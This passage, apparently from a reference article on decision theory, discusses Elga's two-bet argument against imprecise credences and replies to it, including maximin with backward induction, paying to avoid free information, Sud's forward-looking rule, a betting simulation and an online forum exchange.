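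On the planning proposal, rejecting A doesn't change your beliefs, but you also form a plan to accept B, and rationality requires you to carry it out. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. In one situation she rejects A and then has to decide about B. In the other she is offered only B. The planning proposal permits her to reject B only in the second situation. But in both situations she has the same beliefs about rain and stands to win or lose the same money on B. Elga asks why breaking a plan should count against rejecting B if she doesn't mind breaking plans. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

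On the sequence proposal, rejecting A is rational and so is rejecting B, but doing one after the other is not. This seems to treat Sally's choice about B the same way in both situations, since rejecting B is always a permissible act. Elga answers that she can still complete an irrational sequence in one situation and not in the other, so rationality still asks more of her after she has rejected A. (His errata correct a paragraph on this proposal that mixes up the two situations. A sentence on planning contains the same slip.)

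The case of Sally relies on the principle that how you came to face a choice shouldn't affect what you may choose. *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2009) proves a related result about people who choose a complete plan in advance. A rule is factual, in their sense, if its recommendations for a set of choices don't depend on whether those choices are part of a larger problem. A rule can be factual only if it ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Many rules for imprecise probabilities leave some options unranked, so they aren't factual. A defender of imprecise credences can therefore say that Elga's principle assumes the complete ranking that she denies. But the principle is plausible in its own right, and she still has to explain how having turned down one bet could give Sally a reason to take another.

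### Resolute choice

Resolute choice theorists, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, think a plan can give you that reason. They hold that you should sometimes follow a plan even when it doesn't particularly serve your desires at the time, because people who stick to their plans satisfy their desires better overall. Elga is convinced by an objection from Michael Bratman, who adapted it from the complaint that rule utilitarians worship rules when they follow them at the expense of doing more good.

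That objection is weaker in Sally's case than in the usual ones. A resolute chooser usually has to pass up something she now prefers, but Sally doesn't prefer rejecting B to accepting it. Her credences leave the choice open, so her plan only has to settle it. Mahtani points out that Bratman himself later argued that a rational person keeps an intention by default, as long as her assessment of the reasons for it doesn't change. This gives Sally some reason to follow through. It doesn't fully answer Elga, because he finds it mysterious how such a default could matter to her rationality without mattering to anything she wants.

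### Imprecision as vagueness

Roberts accepts Elga's claim that rationality requires the same of Sally in both situations, but argues that imprecise credences are compatible with it. He treats "your credence" as a vague term, like "heap". On the theory of vagueness he uses, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms exact, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. Each function in your representor is one acceptable way of making your credence exact. Roberts holds that you should maximize expected value by your own credences, though it may be indeterminate which option does that.

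If Sally rejects both bets, she has definitely made a mistake, because rejecting both is not rational on any credence function. But it is indeterminate where the mistake lies. On functions that give H less than 0.4, she was wrong to reject A and right to reject B. On functions that give H more than 0.6, it is the other way round. So when she has turned down A and is considering B, she isn't definitely required to accept it. If her credence is below 0.4, accepting B would add a second mistake to the first. Accepting B is rational on the same functions when it is the only bet on offer, so in both situations it is indeterminate whether rationality requires her to accept it.

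This is the most direct answer to the case of Sally, but it gives her little help in choosing. After rejecting A, she knows that if she also rejects B, she will certainly have been irrational somewhere, but someone who cares only about money has no reason to mind that. Roberts also concedes a good deal to Elga. On his reading, every way of making your credence exact gives a single number, so it is definitely true that you have a sharp credence, and only its value is indeterminate. Roberts himself doubts that Elga's argument can be answered if imprecise credences are intervals rather than vague numbers. Joyce thinks that any single number is the wrong response to unspecific evidence, so he may not want this defence.

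### Changing your mind

Moss replies by comparing people with imprecise credences to people in moral dilemmas. Someone torn between two duties may act on one today and the other tomorrow. Similarly, Moss thinks you act by "identifying with" one function in your representor, and you may later identify with a different one without having learned anything.

In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Benjamin Lennertz retells Moss's main example. Your elderly mother must move in with you or with your sister in a distant city, and you can't tell where she would be happier. After agonizing, you decide she would be happier with you. A friend then offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the tickets. The next morning you have second thoughts, without any new evidence. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and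 you refuse because you expect to be flying to visit her. Making both trades would have gained you a bus ticket, but it seems harsh to call you irrational for refusing both.

Moss doesn't conclude that you may reject both of Elga's bets. People rarely change their minds within seconds and without effort, so someone who rejects A and then immediately rejects B usually hasn't changed her mind. Mahtani grants that Moss is right about cases like the mother's, but says that Elga's case survives if the bets come close together and concern something not worth agonizing over. However, Elga's thesis is about perfectly rational agents, and how quickly people can change their minds doesn't explain why an agent who could change her mind instantly would be irrational to reject both bets.

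Lennertz tries to fill this gap by explaining what it means to identify with a credence. He thinks it is a kind of acceptance, which means taking something for granted for a practical purpose without necessarily believing it. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, and an engineer can accept Newton's laws when working out where a projectile will land. Someone whose range for rain is [0.1, 0.8] can likewise accept a probability of 0.3 when she decides what to wear. She should then act on what she rationally accepts, as people do in other parts of life, so imprecise credences need no special decision rule.

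Critics might object that such a person has a sharp credence that changes from time to time. Moss was willing to call this "a distinction without a difference", but Lennertz disagrees, because the person's imprecise credence stays the same while what she accepts changes. On his view, Sally's two situations also differ in a relevant way. She believes the same things in both, but after rejecting A she may already have accepted a probability that makes B a good bet.

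Lennertz says that switching back and forth is irrational even for someone who can do it, because it leaves her too fractured to deliberate. This is a good reason not to reject pairs of bets repeatedly, but a weaker reason not to reject a single pair, since one switch between A and B hardly prevents anyone from deliberating.

Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, argues that what lets Moss's rule, Sud's rule and Susanna Rinard's vagueness view handle Elga's bets also makes them fail in another case. He uses the earlier urn of red, blue and yellow marbles. You draw two marbles, putting the first back before drawing the second. Before either draw, you choose between betting on red and betting on blue for the first marble, and then between "not red" and "not blue" for the second. As before, many people prefer "red" and "not red".

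No single function makes both of those bets the better choice, so to choose them you would have to switch functions in between, which Moss's account makes rare. If your function gives blue exactly 1/3, the same as red, you would be indifferent, but then a slightly larger prize for blue should make you prefer the bet on blue, and Bradley thinks it needn't. You could call these preferences irrational, but they are one of the standard reasons for believing in imprecise credences.

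### Unstable betting

Mahtani thinks imprecise credences typically show up as unstable behaviour. Suppose your credence range for R is [0.1, 0.8] and someone sells tickets that pay $1 if R is true. You would reliably buy one for less than 10 cents and reliably refuse one for more than 80. At prices in between, you would decide on a whim, and you could easily have decided the other way with the same evidence and desires. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a jar you saw briefly holds at least 150 sweets.

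Mahtani uses unstable betting to strengthen Elga's challenge. An adequate rule must allow unstable betting but still make it irrational to reject both bets. The midpoint rule doesn't allow unstable betting, and permissive rules let you reject both bets. Elga concedes in his errata that maximin expected utility escapes his original argument, but it does so only if you can predict, while considering bet A, how you will respond to bet B. Mahtani replies that you can't predict this if you would decide about B on a whim. The planning and sequence proposals survive her challenge if they apply only to some series of choices, because your betting could then be unstable in general but consistent across Elga's two bets. The case of Sally remains an objection to both proposals.

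A defender of maximin can question whether unstable betting is the defining feature of an imprecise credence. Joyce bases his case for imprecision on unspecific evidence, not on wavering, and someone who always followed maximin would refuse every ticket that cost more than 10 cents.

Mahtani also argues that Elga's own view faces the challenge. If people can have sharp credences and still bet unstably, then sharp credences don't explain why they wouldn't reject both bets. But if sharp credences guarantee stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational, since almost all of us waver over some bets. Elga could say that we merely fall short of an ideal. Mahtani answers that an ideal doesn't explain why ordinary people, who waver all the time, would never be so foolish as to reject both bets.

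A simpler explanation of why they wouldn't is that they can see, without a sharp credence in rain, that accepting both bets beats rejecting both whatever happens. Elga can use this explanation to answer Mahtani, but a defender of imprecise credences can use it too.

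## Decision rules that look ahead and the value of free information

Elga's argument works only if every decision rule for imprecise credences fails. In 2010 he counted maximin expected utility among the rules that let you reject both bets, which is correct if you apply the rule to each bet separately. If your credence in rain is the range [0.1, 0.8], the lowest expected value of each bet is negative, so maximin requires declining both.

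While you are considering A, you know that B is coming, so you can use backward induction, settling the last choice first and then working back to the earlier one. If you have accepted A, you will accept B, because adding B gives you a certain $5, while stopping at A has a worst expected value of −$5. If you have rejected A, you will reject B too. Since accepting A leads to a certain $5 and rejecting it leads to nothing, you accept A and then B.

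The case of Sally causes no trouble either. After rejecting A, you would treat B exactly as if nobody had ever offered you A.

### Elga's concession

This is the reasoning behind Elga's concession in his 2012 errata. Seidenfeld had pressed closely related points in a long email correspondence, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had independently explained the mistake in *Unsharp Sharpness*. Sahlin and Weirich assume that you expect to follow maximin at the second choice even if you depart from it at the first.

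Chandler assumes you are certain that you will choose rationally, that your opinion about rain won't change, and that you will remember what you did about A. Given these conditions, he proves that maximin never lets you reject both bets, whatever your range. If the lower end of your range is above 0.4, B has a positive expected value for every credence in the range, so you would accept B after rejecting A. If the lower end is 0.4 or less, the worst expected value of rejecting A is at most $0, while that of accepting A is at least $5, because you can always add B. In that case, maximin requires you to accept A.

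Foresight doesn't do the same for E-admissibility, because you can't predict a choice that your rule leaves open. Suppose you think you have a 50% chance of accepting B, whatever you do about A. On the function that gives rain a probability of 0.8, A is worth −$5 and B is worth $10. Accepting A is worth −$5 plus half of $10, or $0, while rejecting A is worth half of $10, or $5. So E-admissibility permits you to reject A. It then permits you to reject B, because rejecting B is best on the function that gives rain a probability of 0.1.

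### Paying not to look

Maximin does worse when you can learn something before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good proved that a sharp believer who maximizes expected value never expects to lose by learning something first, as long as learning is free and doesn't affect the payoffs. If you choose now, you pick the option with the highest average value across the possible answers. Learning first lets you pick the best option for each answer instead. The average value of those choices can't be lower, since you could always ignore the answer and choose what you would have chosen without it.

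Suppose someone offers you a bet on the toss in White's coin game that wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. Before you see which side is up, the bet is worth $0.50. If your credence in p is exactly 0.8, seeing "p" raises your credence in heads to 0.8 and makes the bet worth $1.40. Seeing "not-p" lowers it to 0.2 and makes the bet worth −$0.40, so you would decline. You are equally likely to see either side, so looking first is worth $0.70 on average, which is $0.20 more than betting without looking.

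Now suppose your range for p is [0.1, 0.8]. The bet is still worth exactly $0.50 before you look, because every function gives heads a probability of 1/2. After "p", your range for heads is [0.1, 0.8] and the bet's worst expected value is −$0.70. After "not-p", the range is [0.2, 0.9] and the worst expected value is −$0.40. Under maximin, you decline in both cases. You can foresee this, so looking is worth nothing to you, and you would pay $0.25 to bet without looking.

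| Plan | Heads | Tails | Worst expected value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $0.25 and bet without looking | $1.75 | −$1.25 | $0.25 |
| Look, then bet whatever you see | $2 | −$1 | $0.50 |
| Look, then decline whatever you see | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Looking and betting anyway leaves you $0.25 better off than paying, whether the coin landed heads or tails. So the rule that passed Elga's test has led you to choose a dominated plan.

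The problem arises because maximin uses a different function after each landing. After "p", the worst case for the bet is the function that gives p a probability of 0.1. After "not-p", it is the one that gives p 0.8. No single function makes declining the better choice both times. If you were going to act on any one function in your representor, Good's theorem would apply, and looking would be worth at least $0.50.

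In his errata, Elga credits Seidenfeld with first showing, in 2004, that maximin can require you to pay to avoid relevant information. The conflict with Good's result was known earlier. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) show that whenever a proposition dilates, there is a bet on it that you would accept now but reject whichever answer you learned. They also prove that if your credences are imprecise, adding suitable independent events, one of them a fair coin toss, always produces a proposition that dilates. The paper names Wasserman, but not Seidenfeld, among those who find these reversals unacceptable. It also mentions two researchers who found dilation in an expert system and recommended not gathering the information.

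### Plans and single choices

Before looking, you prefer betting to declining, but you know that you will prefer declining whichever side you see. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that you won't want to carry out the plan that looks best at the start.

If you judge whole plans, looking and betting anyway is at least as good by maximin's standard as any other plan. You could easily follow it if a friend would place the bet for you after you looked. Otherwise, you would have to be resolute and bet even though declining is the maximin choice after looking. This would take more resolve than Sally needed, because her credences permitted her to accept B. Elga's complaint about following a plan for its own sake is therefore stronger here.

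If you judge each choice as it comes, paying the $0.25 makes sense, because you expect to turn down a good bet if you look. Chandler remarks that rationality doesn't require you to be able to bind yourself to future acts, so you can't be at fault for lacking that ability. People sensibly limit their own future choices, for instance by leaving their credit cards at home, but they do so to guard against weakness or temptation. Here you are paying to stop yourself from applying a rule you still think is correct to better information.

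Elga could use this case to renew his argument. If a rational person never knowingly follows a dominated plan, maximin fails after all. In his errata he says only that some people find such verdicts surprising or counterintuitive.

Bradley traces maximin's trouble with information to its violation of the independence axiom, on which mixing the same third option into two others shouldn't change which of them is better. Maximin's sensitivity to how options are combined also helped it with Elga's bets. On every credence function, B adds the same expected value whether or not you hold A, yet maximin rejects B alone and accepts it alongside A, because each bet insures you against the other's worst case. A defender of maximin can't easily keep this answer to Elga while avoiding the trouble with information.

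### How much of Good's theorem survives

Other rules, such as maximality, are more favorable to information. Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value on every function. According to Molinari's *Trust the Evidence* (2023), Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* proves that a version of maximality for series of choices always permits you to accept free information, but sometimes also permits you to pay to avoid it.

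In the coin game, both betting and declining are permissible after you look. Looking would clearly be better than paying if you were sure to bet afterwards. But you might decline and end up with nothing, while paying $0.25 and betting is worth $0.25 on every function, so the rule permits both looking and paying.

Bradley and Steele hold that a theory shouldn't *require* you to accept a sure loss, but needn't forbid every series of choices that leads to one. By that standard, maximality does better than maximin, which requires you to pay. Elga would object to both rules because he wants one that forbids dominated plans.

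Molinari suggests that you can value evidence without a rule for series of choices, by deferring to the opinions you would have if you learned it. In the coin game, your credence in heads given that "p" is showing is already [0.1, 0.8], the range you will have after seeing it, so you agree in advance with your better-informed self. Molinari defends two formal versions of this idea, Strong and Weak Total Trust, and imprecise believers who conditionalize satisfy both. Neither principle requires you to adopt the wider range for heads now, the absurd demand familiar from White's Reflection argument.

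That is a good defence of conditionalizing an imprecise credence. It is a weaker defence of the person with the bet, who trusts the beliefs she would have with more evidence but still pays to avoid getting that evidence. Molinari accepts that agents with imprecise credences may sometimes pay to avoid evidence. The result places the fault in the decision rule rather than the credences, but Elga's original challenge was to find a good decision rule.

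### Looking ahead without maximin

Sud's *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (2013) proposes a rule that looks ahead but still leaves many bets optional. A series of choices is admissible if at least one of the agent's credence functions ranks it best. The rule permits an act only if it belongs to an admissible series starting now. It also forbids an act that could lead, through later permissible choices, to an inadmissible series, if another available act carries no such risk.

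In Elga's case, rejecting A is risky because you might then reject B. Accepting A is safe because taking A alone is best on some credence functions and taking both bets is best on others. So you must accept A, after which B is optional. The rule does not depend on past choices, so it treats Sally the same way in both situations. For a single bet, it reduces to E-admissibility. Sud proves that the rule always leads to an admissible series when you face a finite number of two-way choices between bets on one proposition and learn nothing along the way.

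The rule has some odd consequences. If the bookmaker offered B first, you would have to accept B instead of A. And if your twin, who shares your credences and wants only to make you richer, decides about B for you, you may reject A, even though the same money is at stake. Sud replies that rejecting both bets also seems less clearly irrational when two people do it between them.

A more serious problem arises with three options at a time. Sud imagines a game show in which you choose one of doors 1 to 3 and then one of doors 4 to 6. You know what each door pays if some proposition is true and what it pays if the proposition is false, and your range for the proposition is [0, 1]. The possible totals are these, with the payoff if it is true given first:

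| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 or $1 | $5 or $9 | $11 or $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 or $6 | $1 or $14 | $7 or $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 or $3 | $4 or $11 | $10 or $9 |

At the second choice, each door is best on some credence function, so you may pick any of them. But doors 1 and 5 together always pay less than doors 2 and 6, and so do doors 3 and 5. Doors 2 and 4 always pay less than doors 1 and 6. So whichever door you open first, you may end up with a dominated total, even if you look ahead. Sud concludes that a case like this can repair Elga's argument. Maximin with backward induction avoids the problem by choosing doors 3 and 6, which pay at least $9.

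Susanna Rinard's view, as Bradley describes it, resembles Roberts's treatment of imprecision as vagueness. On her view, for each bet, it is indeterminate whether you may reject it, but it is determinate that you may not reject both.

Bradley's urn example causes trouble for Sud and Rinard as well as Moss. If each bet has a $1 prize, the popular pair, "red" and then "not red", has a total expected value of 1/3 + 2/3, or $1. Let b be the probability of blue. Replacing "not red" with "not blue" changes the total to 4/3 − b, and replacing "red" with "blue" changes it to 2/3 + b. One of these is more than $1 unless b is exactly 1/3, in which case both equal $1. So no probability function strictly favours the popular pair, and the rules that forbid rejecting both of Elga's bets can't account for a strict preference for it, whereas maximin requires one.

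Bradley suggests a possible reply for Sud and Rinard. Elga's bets depend on the same event, while the urn bets depend on different draws, so perhaps only Elga's bets should have to fit together. He also notes that no sharp rule can account for the urn preferences, so the example does not help Elga.

Maximin passes both tests, but Bradley thinks it is too decisive. It ranks every pair of options, and one reason for adopting imprecise credences was to allow people to have no settled preference.

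### Imprecise bettors in a simulation

Philosophers design cases like these to expose a rule's weaknesses, so we can learn little from them about how imprecise believers would do in ordinary betting. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated players. In each game, a player saw four tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. Each test consisted of 1,000 games with the same coin, and the player remembered all earlier tosses. The coins had chances of heads of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The terms of the bets varied with a random number d between 0 and 1. A bet on heads won 1 − d or lost d, and a bet on tails won d or lost 1 − d.

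The standard Bayesian player, Stan, treated every bias as equally probable at the start. The main imprecise player started with estimates of the chance of heads ranging from 0.01 to 0.99, and the extreme estimates were as hard to shift as if they rested on a hundred earlier tosses. To choose, it gave a bet's highest expected value a weight of 3/4 and its lowest a weight of 1/4. This rule had done better than other imprecise rules in earlier tests.

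Suppose eight of the first nine tosses land heads and d is 0.7. Stan's credence in heads is 9/11, or about 0.82, so Stan bets on heads. The imprecise player's range is still about [0.08, 0.98]. The weighted value is about 0.06 for heads and 0.39 for tails, so the imprecise player bets on tails, which is a bad bet if the coin's real chance of heads is 0.9.

The imprecise player did about as well as Stan with the less biased coins and worse with the extremely biased ones. In the group's earlier work, every version of the imprecise player did worse than Stan for at least one bias, whatever its decision rule, and none did better overall. A player with a narrower set of functions would learn faster, but the set would represent the player's initial ignorance less faithfully. A player with the widest possible set would never learn, and would still have a range of [0, 1] for heads after a hundred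 heads in a row. Peden and colleagues call this trade-off the Ambiguity Dilemma. They also tried an update rule that discards functions that gave the evidence a much lower probability than others did, but this made no significant difference to the player's winnings.

The task suits Stan well because a coin with a fixed bias soon provides enough evidence to correct a poor starting credence. The stranger's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish doesn't provide evidence like this. The simulation shows that ranges wide enough to express ignorance can put you at a disadvantage while you are learning, but it doesn't show whether Stan's evidence justified starting at exactly 1/2.

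### An exchange about doing good

In July 2026, Vasco Grilo posted a link to Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Grilo agreed with Elga that credences should be sharp, and used the paper to dismiss an argument that relies on imprecise credences to conclude that impartial altruists are never justified in preferring one action to another.

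Michael St Jules replied that someone with imprecise credences should accept bet A, because rejecting it leaves some chance of rejecting both bets unless you can guarantee that you will accept B. Apart from that risk, he argued, accepting and rejecting A are incomparable, so the risk should decide the matter. Grilo objected that imprecise credences are supposed to leave A optional. St Jules answered that they do when A is the only bet on offer, but needn't when you know that B is coming. He later added that this was just backward induction and required no commitment to a plan. Another commenter, Evan LaForge, made the same point with a sports example. He would refuse 2:1 odds on either of two unfamiliar teams, but would accept both bets together for a guaranteed profit.

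St Jules is right about Elga's two bets, and Sud's rule gives the same advice for much the same reason. But in Sud's game show, every first choice carries the risk that St Jules wants to avoid, so St Jules's reply doesn't work for every series of choices.

Elga's concession about maximin doesn't support the argument that Grilo dismissed, either. Maximin ranks all your options, so an altruist who followed it could still have a reason to prefer one action to another. To conclude that no action is preferable, you need a rule that leaves actions unranked, and Elga never conceded that his objection fails against such a rule.
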